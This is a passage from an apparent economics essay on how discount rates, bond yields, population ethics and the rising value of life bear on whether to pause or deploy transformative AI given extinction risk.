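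Faster growth and a higher risk of extinction both raise r, and *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that market interest rates should rise if investors expect either one. Rates could also rise for a reason the Ramsey rule leaves out. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models people who expect AI to take over paid work and to earn income mainly for those already wealthy when it arrives. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. A planner should not count that competition as a reason to care less about the future, because a larger share for one person leaves a smaller share for others.

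Ordinary deaths affect the discount rate differently from extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) compares a selfish person with a family line that cares about its descendants. The selfish person discounts at the individual death rate plus the extinction rate h, since either kind of death ends their consumption. In a family line of constant size, births offset ordinary deaths but cannot offset extinction, so its discount rate is just h if it has no other reason to discount.

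They draw the paradoxical conclusion that people who recognize that extinction is likely care less about the future, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. Suppose every year has a utility of 6 and ρ is 1%. The future is worth 6/0.03 = 200 if h is 2%, 300 if h is 1% and 600 if h is zero. Cutting the hazard from 2% to 1% gains 100, but cutting it from 1% to zero gains 300, so a safety measure that removes one percentage point of risk is worth less when other dangers remain.

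The paradox doesn't hold for a measure that removes the whole danger. Eliminating a 2% hazard gains 400 in this example, compared with 300 for a 1% hazard. So whether a greater danger weakens the case for a pause depends on how much of the danger the pause can remove.

Deploying AI and pausing it also lead to different hazards, so the planner needs a separate discount rate for each. Suppose AI in use adds a hazard of 1% a year to a background hazard of 0.2% from nuclear war and engineered diseases. With ρ at 1%, the planner discounts life-years at 2.2% if people use the AI and at 1.2% if they don't. At a constant utility of 6, the future is worth 273 with the AI and 500 without it. A one-time extinction risk, δ, multiplies the value of the whole future by 1 − δ, so a planner who also included it in the discount rate by adding it to h would count the same danger twice.

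## Where the discount rate comes from

The calculations so far mostly set pure time preference, ρ, at 1%, a round number with no special justification. Economists choose discount rates either prescriptively, by judging how much a society ought to care about later well-being, or descriptively, by observing the returns people demand when they save, lend and invest.

### Ethics or markets

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician behind the Ramsey rule, took the prescriptive view. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones. Nicholas Stern followed him in the 2006 climate review, setting ρ at 0.1% a year solely to account for the risk of extinction. With γ = 1 and growth of 1.3% a year, his social discount rate was 1.4%.

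The climate economist William Nordhaus took the descriptive view. He chose ρ = 1.5% and γ = 2, which at 2% growth give a discount rate of 5.5%, close to the return he saw on ordinary investments. $100 of climate damage a century from now is worth $25 today at Stern's rate and 41 cents at Nordhaus's. This gap explains much of why Stern wanted immediate, deep cuts in emissions and Nordhaus wanted gradual ones.

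Nordhaus bases his case on what the money could earn elsewhere. If investments earn 5.5%, $100 grows to about $520 in 30 years, so spending it to prevent $300 of damage in 30 years would leave people worse off than investing it. Critics of Stern add that his parameters imply absurd sacrifices. In a simple economy where capital always earns 4% and nothing else drives growth, a planner with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.1% would save 97.5% of all output. With γ = 2, the planner would still save 49%.

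Defenders of the prescriptive view reply that market returns reflect how living people plan their own lives, and that people born next century cannot trade in today's markets. Descriptive economists also have to choose which market's returns to use. Shares have earned far more than government bonds, partly because they are riskier.

The argument from alternative investments applies to consumption lost by pausing AI, since other investments can replace it. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the returns.

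### How the choice of ρ changes the risk cutoff

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. Their median social discount rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. The medians for its components were 0.5% for ρ, 1 for γ and 1.6% for growth. The economists were thinking of ordinary growth, so their 2% doesn't carry over to a world that grows by 10% a year, though their ρ carries over more easily.

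The table shows the risk cutoff for each source's ρ, assuming that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% without lengthening lives and that population stays constant.

| Source of ρ | ρ | Cutoff with γ = 1 | Cutoff with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Median expert | 0.5% | 62% | 2.2% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 42% | 4.3% |

A lower ρ makes the planner more cautious when γ = 2 and bolder when γ = 1. With γ = 2, ordinary growth brings people close to the utility ceiling anyway, so AI mainly gets them there sooner. A patient planner cares little about that and a great deal about the centuries that extinction would destroy. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so the gap in utility between fast and slow growth keeps widening, and a patient planner gives those later gains almost full weight. The 75% therefore depends on 10% growth lasting for many centuries, which is hard to believe.

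Caring more about the future does not settle whether to deploy. A planner who adopts Stern's ρ also has to choose γ, and Stern's choice of γ = 1 would favor taking the gamble.

### What governments prescribe

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets discount rates for federal agencies in Circular A-4. The 2003 version tells agencies to calculate every result twice, at 3% and at 7%. The 3% comes from the real return on long-term government bonds and the 7% from the average pre-tax return on private capital. Agencies may also show results at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. The Biden administration replaced both rates with 2% in November 2023, after bond returns had fallen for decades. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw that revision and restore the 2003 version.

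The UK Treasury's manual, the Green Book, derives its discount rate from the Ramsey rule. The 2022 edition uses 1.5% for time preference and catastrophic risk plus 2% for growth (with γ = 1), for a total of 3.5%. This rate applies for the first 30 years, then falls in steps to 1% after 300 years. For risks to health and life, the Green Book drops the growth term and starts at 1.5%.

| Rate | $100 in 30 years is worth today |
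|---|---|
| 7% (US, higher rate) | $12 |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $19 |
| 3.5% (UK, general) | $35 |
| 3% (US, lower rate) | $41 |
| 2% (median expert; US revision of 2023) | $55 |
| 1.5% (UK, health and life) | $64 |
| 1.4% (Stern) | $66 |

The UK Treasury counts a life saved in 30 years as 64% of a life saved today. US agencies instead usually raise the VSL as incomes grow, then discount it like any other sum of money. If the VSL rises by 1% a year, a life saved in 30 years counts for 55% of one saved today at the lower discount rate and 17% at the higher one.

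Neither government designed its rates for explosive growth. If consumption grew by 10% a year, the Green Book's formula would give 11.5% instead of 3.5%, and the $100 would be worth about $3. The rate for health and life would stay at 1.5%. A planner who models extinction separately would need to lower that 1.5%, because one percentage point of it allows for catastrophes and other disruptions that end a policy's benefits. Without that point, the rate would be 0.5%, and a life saved in 30 years would count for 86% of one saved today.

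### What investors seem to expect from AI

If growth and extinction risk help determine interest rates, economists can also use those rates and the Ramsey rule to infer what investors expect. Chow and colleagues make this argument about AI. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. They therefore lend less, and the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, rises. With log utility and ρ at 1%, growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%.

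Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them.

To check the link between real rates and growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. They also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the estimate, and by 0.53 points on average. In the regressions on these changes, expected growth explained at most a tenth of the movement in rates. In their November 2023 draft, they also promised a test of cause and effect based on patents, but they had not finished it.

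This coefficient is γ in the Ramsey rule, and a value of 0.53 would mean that utility has no ceiling. Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure. Errors in measuring growth expectations also tend to push such estimates towards zero, so the true value may well be higher.

Most of the evidence on how the prospect of death affects saving and education comes from risks to individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people expected the world to go on after they died. For a danger that everyone shares, Chow and colleagues cite little beyond Cold War studies. These include a suggestive finding from 19 rich countries that people saved less where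 fear of nuclear war was greater.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) first applied the argument in *AGI and the EMH*, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away, or else that markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. Rates have risen since. In an interview on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range, and he thought the fight against inflation had probably caused most of the rise. He read the rate as evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but said 5% growth would be hard to detect from real rates.

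### How much a bond yield can reveal

A modest probability is hard to detect from a bond yield. Suppose that before a bond matures, AI has a probability p of either killing everyone or making people so rich that the bond's payment is worthless to them. The bond then loses at most a share p of its price. If it matures in T years, this raises its yearly yield by at most −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance within the bond's life | Largest rise, 10-year bond | Largest rise, 30-year bond |
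|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 2.75% yield would be hard to explain if investors were nearly certain of explosive growth within 30 years, but it is compatible with a 10% chance of explosive growth or of extinction. Halperin said that long-term rates had risen by 3 or 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, which would easily hide a signal of 0.4 points. Yet a planner with γ = 2 may need to know whether the extinction risk is 2% or 10% to decide whether to deploy.

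Even a large rise in the rate would leave the planner unsure whether to pause, because the rate rises both with hopes of abundance, which are a reason to go ahead, and with fears of extinction, which are a reason to stop.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Changes in bond yields around AI news are easier to interpret than the level of yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, then repeated the exercise with 15 days on each side. To see what chance would produce, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years.

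Yields fell, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about growth. At some maturities the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a fall that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one, which makes the longer-window result weak evidence.

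Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where a fall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time when measured over the shorter window. Removing any single release made little difference, but removing certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. One release came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023.

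In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. The second figure adds up to 2.93 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start out believing that the yearly chance was at least that high. A chance of 2.93% a year comes to 58% over 30 years, which few bond traders can have believed in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the sizes of these effects surprising and turn to other explanations.

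In a later test, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, whose weights companies keep private, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A planner who wanted to infer growth expectations from bond yields would have to explain this difference.

One proposed explanation for why yields fall on news that should raise growth is that faster growth would make the US government's debt safer, so investors accept a lower return on it. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue this in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against a US default, which barely moved around most releases.

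### Who sets the rate

The Ramsey rule assumes that one typical person owns everything in the economy. But AI might enrich shareholders and leave workers poorer, and workers who fear for their wages save more. Caleb Maresca models this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. In his earlier model, where people race to build up wealth before AI arrives, interest rates rose instead. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on who expects to gain from it and what they can do about it beforehand.

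Borrowing by AI companies pushes interest rates up. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought that demand for data centers was probably raising rates already. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 (Wachter and Wachter 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*), and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion over five years. Companies borrow on this scale because they expect profits, but they could make those profits without 10% growth, and they don't need any view about extinction to expect them.

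Market prices also give little weight to the beliefs of people with little money. Suppose investors with 10% of all wealth see a 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years, and everyone else sees a 1% chance. If they all have log utility, bond prices reflect the wealth-weighted average probability, 5.9%. This probability adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the 30-year yield. If the first group owns only 1% of the wealth, the increase is at most 0.05 points.

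In an efficient market, investors who expect AI to cause extinction or explosive growth should bet on higher interest rates until bond prices are right. They could borrow 30-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price once yields have risen. A rise of one percentage point would cut the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 26%. But someone who expects extinction benefits from this bet only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the profit. Someone who expects explosive growth would profit if it happened, but an extra dollar would then do them little good.

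People who expect extinction could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, which works even if nobody else changes their mind. But banks limit what they lend and want repayments to begin soon. So the absence of a large bet on extinction is only weak evidence that informed people think it unlikely.

### Using a market rate to decide on a pause

A planner can use the market rate to price ordinary spending. If a government borrows at a real rate of 2.75% to pay for safety research, $1 billion spent today costs taxpayers about $2.3 billion in 30 years. A planner who also uses the investors' rate to discount the consumption lost in a pause should use their growth forecast too. Investors who lend at 2.75% evidently don't expect 10% growth, and under their forecast, delaying AI means losing much less consumption than it would with 10% growth.

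A bond yield alone does not determine ρ, because the estimate also depends on γ. With growth of 2% and a real rate of 2.75%, the Ramsey rule gives a ρ of 0.75% if γ is 1, and −1.25% if γ is 2. A negative ρ would mean that people care more about later years than about this one. Allowing for uncertain growth raises the estimate by an amount that depends on γ and on how uncertain people are. Because life-years keep their value as people get richer, ρ is the part of the discount rate that matters most for survival.

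Bond prices also omit the harm that one person's risk-taking does to others. The interest rate reflects the danger to savers' own plans, but not the danger to children, to people too poor to save, or to anyone who would have been born later.

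## Whether future generations count

Deciding how much future generations count involves two questions that are easily confused. One is how much less a year of well-being counts because it comes later, which is pure time preference, ρ. The other is whether people who never come into existence lose anything. Consider a woman who would be born in 2080. If she will be born whatever the planner does, a planner with ρ = 1% counts her first year as 0.58 of a year today. If AI kills everyone in 2030, she is never born, and the value of ρ doesn't settle whether that is a loss to her. A planner who weighs all dates equally (ρ = 0) can still think that extinction takes nothing from people who never exist.

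### How each view changes the sum

On the total view, the planner adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so a good life that never starts makes the sum smaller. On the person-affecting view, the planner counts only people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision. Since extinction would prevent all later births, these are roughly the 8 billion people alive today. On a critical-level view, a new life adds its well-being minus a fixed threshold. The total view is the special case in which the threshold is zero (*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, 2020).

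Suppose everyone has a utility of 6 points a year, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and the population would stay constant for 1,000 years without extinction. For each person now alive, the loss from extinction is 40 × 6 = 240 points on the person-affecting view and 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 points on the total view. With a critical level of 3 points a year, each of the 960 years lived by new people counts for 6 − 3 = 3 points, so the loss is 240 + 960 × 3 = 3,120 points.

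Each view has a drawback. The total view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members live very well, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical level can avoid this, but if utility is bounded, the level may be above the maximum. With γ = 2, no year can have a utility above 7, so a critical level of 7.5 would make every future life lower the sum.

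The person-affecting view fits the common belief that a couple who decide against having a child have not wronged anyone. But Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that large choices change who is later conceived, so future people are rarely worse off than they would otherwise have been. A planner who strictly held this view would have no reason to avoid leaving a ruined world to the people of 2150.

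### Births in Jones's model

Jones takes the total view. If people die at a yearly rate m and are born at a rate b, a population of N₀ grows to N₀e^((b−m)t) after t years. Multiplying by e^(−ρt) for time preference gives N₀e^(−(ρ−b+m)t), so the planner discounts each year's average well-being at an effective rate of ρ − b + m. A planner who counts only the living multiplies by each person's chance of still being alive, e^(−mt), and discounts at ρ + m, which is higher by the birth rate b.

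Jones specifies only the difference ρ − b. If we set b at 1%, the death rate without AI, the population stays constant without AI and the effective rate is ρ, which is 2% in his main case and 0.55% in his case with less discounting. The table shows the risk cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2. The rows that count everyone are Jones's results.

| ρ | Who counts | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved by AI |
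|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Everyone | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 2% | Only the living | 8.6% | 23.8% |
| 0.55% | Everyone | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 0.55% | Only the living | 6.2% | 36.5% |

Lowering ρ shifts the cutoffs in the same direction for both planners, but much further for the planner who counts everyone. If only the living count, the cutoffs at ρ = 0 are still 4.8% and 52%, because death limits how long each person can benefit.

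### Why longer lives reverse the result

If lives don't get longer, reaching the utility ceiling sooner is worth 25 points out of a possible 350 at an effective discount rate of 2%, and 39 out of 1,273 at 0.55%. As the rate falls, the value of the whole future rises without limit, but this gain can never exceed 50 points, so the cutoff falls towards zero.

If AI halves the death rate, the effective rate falls by half a percentage point, which matters far more when the rate is already low.

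| Effective rate without AI | Effective rate if AI halves the death rate | Cutoff, death rate unchanged | Cutoff, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 0.75% | 0.25% | 3.9% | 68% |
| 0.55% | 0.05% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 0.51% | 0.01% | 2.9% | 98% |

Cutoffs above 90% require an effective rate very close to zero. Jones leaves out other causes of extinction. Including a background hazard of 0.2% a year would raise both of his low rates by that amount and lower the cutoff from 91% to 68%.

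The 91% cutoff also depends on the population growing 0.5% a year forever. Half the value of the future with AI comes after the year 3400, when there would be about 8 trillion people. If the population stopped growing after 200 years, at 2.7 times today's level, the cutoff would be 50%.

In Jones's example with a fixed number of births, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. With 80 million births a year, the population would rise from 8 billion to 16 billion as lives lengthened from 100 years to 200, and then stop growing.

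But this result depends on the population doubling. If the Earth could support only 8 billion people, births would have to fall to 40 million a year, and total life-years would stay the same. On the total view, one life of 200 years is worth as much as two successive lives of 100 years, so the planner would accept no risk to lengthen lives. This planner values longer lives only if they increase the number of people alive at once, whereas a person-affecting planner values them for the sake of the people who live longer.

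Growiec and Prettner allow for views between these extremes by giving population size a weight from 0 to 1. At 1 the planner adds up everyone's well-being, and at 0 the planner cares only about the average at each date. In Jones's case with less discounting, a weight of 0.5 lowers the cutoff from 91% to 47%, and a weight of 0 lowers it to 3.1%, the same as if AI had not lengthened anyone's life.

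### Astronomical waste

Bostrom considered much larger populations in 2003. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, it would hold 10²³ people, and each second that settlement was delayed would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

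Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible, because a delay loses only a small part of a very long future while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its value. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to 10 million years, and a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a billion.

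This result requires a very low rate of time preference. Bostrom says some discounting would not change his conclusion, but a constant yearly rate changes it greatly. At ρ = 1%, a one-year delay reduces the present value of the future by about 1%, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about one year. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, the same reduction justifies up to about ten years.

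### When other dangers remain

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that high extinction risk makes the expected future short. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century has the same value and the same extinction risk. The expected future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

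In this model, halving the risk for the current century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Removing it entirely is worth only one century, because all the later risks remain. Thorstad also considers the case where centuries become more valuable over time. Safety work today is then worth less if later risks are high. For example, if a century's value rises with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like ours when the risk is 20% a century and 495 when it is 2%.

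The same argument works with a yearly hazard, h. Adding up the chance of surviving to each future year gives an expected future of 1/h years.

| Yearly background hazard, h | Expected future | Value of lowering the one-time extinction risk by one percentage point | Largest risk cut a one-year pause could need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 years | 5 years | 0.2 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.1 points |
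| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.01 points |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in a billion |

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if the hazard is as low as in the last row. The risk cuts in the last column are upper limits because they count the year of waiting as worthless, although people would go on living ordinary lives. So even if the expected future is only 500 years, a total planner who doesn't discount should accept a one-year pause that lowers the extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points. Thorstad's argument rules out the astronomical numbers, but the case for short pauses that make AI safer is still strong without them.

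*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much background risk can change a cost estimate. It examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. On the most favorable of three estimates of that danger, the original calculation put the cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 for each future life-year saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because many of the people saved from a pandemic would have no descendants alive a million years later.

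Thorstad also objects to arguments that rely on seemingly small reductions in extinction risk over all of history. In 2013 Bostrom argued that lowering that risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, even if humanity stayed on Earth for a billion years with a population of one billion. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the extinction risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century, which no pause today could ensure.

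The future could still be very long if today's dangers are temporary, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out before the period ended.

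Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, because it comes from powerful new technologies and later ones will probably be even more powerful. He doesn't address the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting the world under a single authority able to manage other risks. That possibility means a permanent ban would forgo more, but also that more would be lost if a deployed AI killed everyone.

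### Comparisons that don't depend on time preference

Ord draws the value of humanity at each date as a curve and measures the future by the area under it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he weighs all dates equally, but some comparisons of this kind come out the same at any ρ. An extinction risk of δ taken now lowers the expected value of every later year by a share δ. A permanent improvement that makes every year better by a share k raises it by k. Discounting affects both in the same way, so the improvement is worth the risk whenever

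(1 − δ)(1 + k) > 1

A 10% improvement in every year justifies a risk of up to 9.1%, whether ρ is 0.1% or 5%. With γ = 2 and no ordinary growth, no rise in consumption, however large, justifies a risk above 14.3%, and this limit also holds at any ρ. In Jones's model, the cutoff falls as the effective rate falls only because ordinary growth would eventually bring the same improvement without AI.

The value of faster progress is less certain. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers moving all progress forward by one year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality. As long as life keeps improving, every year is at least as good as it would have been, and the change is worthwhile at any ρ. But if progress also brings the end forward by a year, for instance because a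 lethal technology is discovered sooner, people lose the year at today's quality and gain nothing.

A planner who discounts enough would accept that loss, because the improvements come first and the missing year comes last. Suppose humanity would end in 500 years and utility rises as it would with γ = 2 and 2% growth. The planner would then want faster progress if ρ is above about 0.43%, a threshold between Stern's 0.1% and the median expert's 0.5%. Ord finds this kind of case for progress troubling because it depends on caring little about the people at the end.

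Ord doesn't judge whether the date of humanity's end is fixed or depends on progress. If the final years were ten times as good as today's, a 10% chance of a fixed end would justify faster progress on average. With γ = 2, a year can never be more than 7/6 as good as one today, so for a constant population the chance would have to exceed 86%. Slowing AI alone is different from slowing all progress, and Ord suggests it may be best to speed up moral and institutional progress while perhaps delaying technology.

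### A long pause and a permanent ban

For a total planner who doesn't discount, decades of waiting matter little compared with the centuries at stake. Someone who counts only people alive now has to consider how many of them will die during the wait. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a person must balance deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe, and that this favors faster development if new technology could greatly extend lives.

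The views can lead to different choices. For example, suppose ρ is zero, the background hazard is 0.2% a year, and a year of life has a utility of 6 without AI and 7 with it. AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, but births adjust so that the population stays constant. Deploying AI now carries a 20% extinction risk, which a 50-year pause would lower to 5%. The table gives expected utility per person now alive.

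| Who counts | Deploy now | Pause for 50 years | Never deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the living | **800** | 747 | 500 |
| Everyone, with a critical level of 3 a year for new people | 1,943 | **2,198** | 1,750 |
| Everyone, with no critical level | 2,800 | **3,294** | 3,000 |

People alive today would do best if AI arrived now, because after a 50-year pause it would come too late for many of them. Both planners who count future people prefer the pause. The one who takes the total view ranks a ban above deploying now, while the one who uses a critical level ranks it below.

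The person-affecting planner prefers immediate deployment entirely because of longer lives. If AI left the death rate at 1%, the three options would be worth 467, 530 and 500 to the living, and this planner would rank them in the same order as the total planner.

On the total view, a permanent ban could be a disaster if humanity needs AI to reach a much larger or safer future. Bostrom counts any event that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that people concerned with the distant future should count the astronomical value that would be lost if humanity never had advanced AI.

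In the example, if a safe AI also lowered the background hazard from 0.2% to 0.1%, deploying now would be worth 5,600 to the total planner and pausing 6,303, compared with 3,000 for a ban. If AI instead raised the hazard to 0.3%, a ban would be best, because pausing would be worth only 2,291. Under the total view, whether a ban is best therefore depends on how AI would affect the other dangers people face.

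The views also differ greatly on how long a pause can last before deploying now would be better. If a safe AI would lower the hazard to 0.1%, and the pause would still reduce the extinction risk from 20% to 5%, the longest worthwhile pause is about 28 years for someone who counts only the living and about 170 years for the total planner.

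## How the price of life rises with income

Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption for an average American today. Under the standard utility function, richer people value a year of life at more years of their own consumption. A society should therefore become less willing to gamble with its survival as it grows richer, and poor people today should be more willing to gamble than rich people.

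Jones's formula is v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average. This becomes 7c − 1 for γ = 2 and 6.5c² − 0.5 for γ = 3. With log utility, v is 6 + ln c. The table shows v, with the dollar value of the life-year in brackets.

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (half the average) | 5.3 ($106,000) | 2.5 ($50,000) | 1.1 ($22,500) |
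| $40,000 (average) | 6 ($240,000) | 6 ($240,000) | 6 ($240,000) |
| $80,000 (twice the average) | 6.7 ($535,000) | 13 ($1.04 million) | 25.5 ($2.04 million) |

As income grows, v can't rise without limit if γ is below 1, and it falls if γ is below about 0.83. With γ = 0.5, for example, v is 7.7 at half the average income and 4.8 at twice the average.

### Measured income elasticities

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, v is the same at every income, so v rises with income only if the elasticity is above 1.

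Estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL range from below 1 to above 1. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman (2017) pooled wage studies from many countries and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2004) followed the American VSL from 1940 to 1980 and found that it rose by 1.5 to 1.7% for each 1% rise in national income per person. If v is 6 at the average income, an elasticity of 0.6 gives a v of 7.9 at half that income and 4.5 at twice that income. An elasticity of 1.6 gives 4.0 at half and 9.1 at twice.

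These estimates may all be right, because the differences between rich and poor workers in the same year are not the same as the differences between a society and its own past. Trammell argues in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that people's financial choices at one date show how utility varies with consumption at that date, but not how utility has changed over time. For example, an American in 1940 could not buy most of what an American buys now. The comparison over time is more relevant to a planner who wants to know how growth will change the price of life, although it covers only one country and four decades.

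*Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiple that averages nearly 3 across countries since 1960, about half of Jones's figure for the United States today. The lower average is consistent with a price of life that rises faster than income. But poor countries have few good wage studies, so any such average depends partly on the utility function economists use to fill the gaps.

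### Why health spending grows

Robert Hall and Jones (2007) used the rising price of life to explain why countries spend a growing share of their income on health. Jones notes that the share has risen in every OECD country with data, so American institutions can't be the whole explanation.

In a simple version of their model, a person divides income between consumption, c, and health spending, s. More health spending lengthens life, and the person maximizes years of life times the utility of each year. The best division is

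s/c = η × v(c)

where η is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1%. Suppose η is 0.03. At today's v of 6, health spending should be 18% of other consumption, or 15% of income. When other consumption has doubled, the best share of income is 17% under log utility, 28% with γ = 2 and 43% with γ = 3.

The share grows only if v rises faster than η falls. Each extra dollar of medicine probably does less good than the one before, so slow growth in v, as under log utility, may not be enough. Aging populations and costlier treatment could also explain part of the rise, so health spending is weak evidence for any particular γ.

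### When a rich society should slow down

Jones applied the same idea to dangerous technology in *Life and Growth*. Suppose each year of progress raises consumption by 2% and carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and no safety research can reduce that chance. Growth is worth its risk until v reaches 2/0.1 = 20. With γ = 2, society should stop after 55 years, when consumption has tripled. With γ = 3, it should stop after 29 years. Under log utility, it should continue for 700 years, and with γ = 0.5 it should never stop, because v falls towards 2. Cases like this lead Jones to conclude that the best growth rate of consumption can fall "all the way to zero".

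In his fuller model, inventors can work either on things to consume or on technologies that save lives. Suppose that 1% more life-saving technology lowers the death rate by β%. As the economy grows, both kinds of research lose value:

- Each 1% rise in consumption reduces the utility of a further 1% rise by (γ − 1)%.
- Each 1% rise in life-saving technology leaves β% fewer deaths for the next 1% to prevent.

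If γ is above 1 + β, consumption loses value faster, so the planner moves researchers into safety. Consumption then grows at only β/(γ − 1) times the rate of life-saving technology. With β = 0.5, that is half as fast if γ = 2 and a quarter as fast if γ = 3. If γ is between 1 and 1 + β, researchers should move out of safety instead.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth does no harm in this fuller model and only competes with safety for researchers. For frontier AI, the model supports moving researchers from capabilities to safety, and it supports a pause only if the pause causes that move.

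### Growing rich enough to buy safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed, more pessimistically, that a larger economy is itself more dangerous. His 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* shows that spending a constant share of output on safety keeps the extinction hazard constant only if the extra danger and the extra protection exactly cancel. Otherwise the hazard rises or falls as the economy grows. His online summary, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has technology advanced enough to destroy itself but too little wealth to pay for protection.

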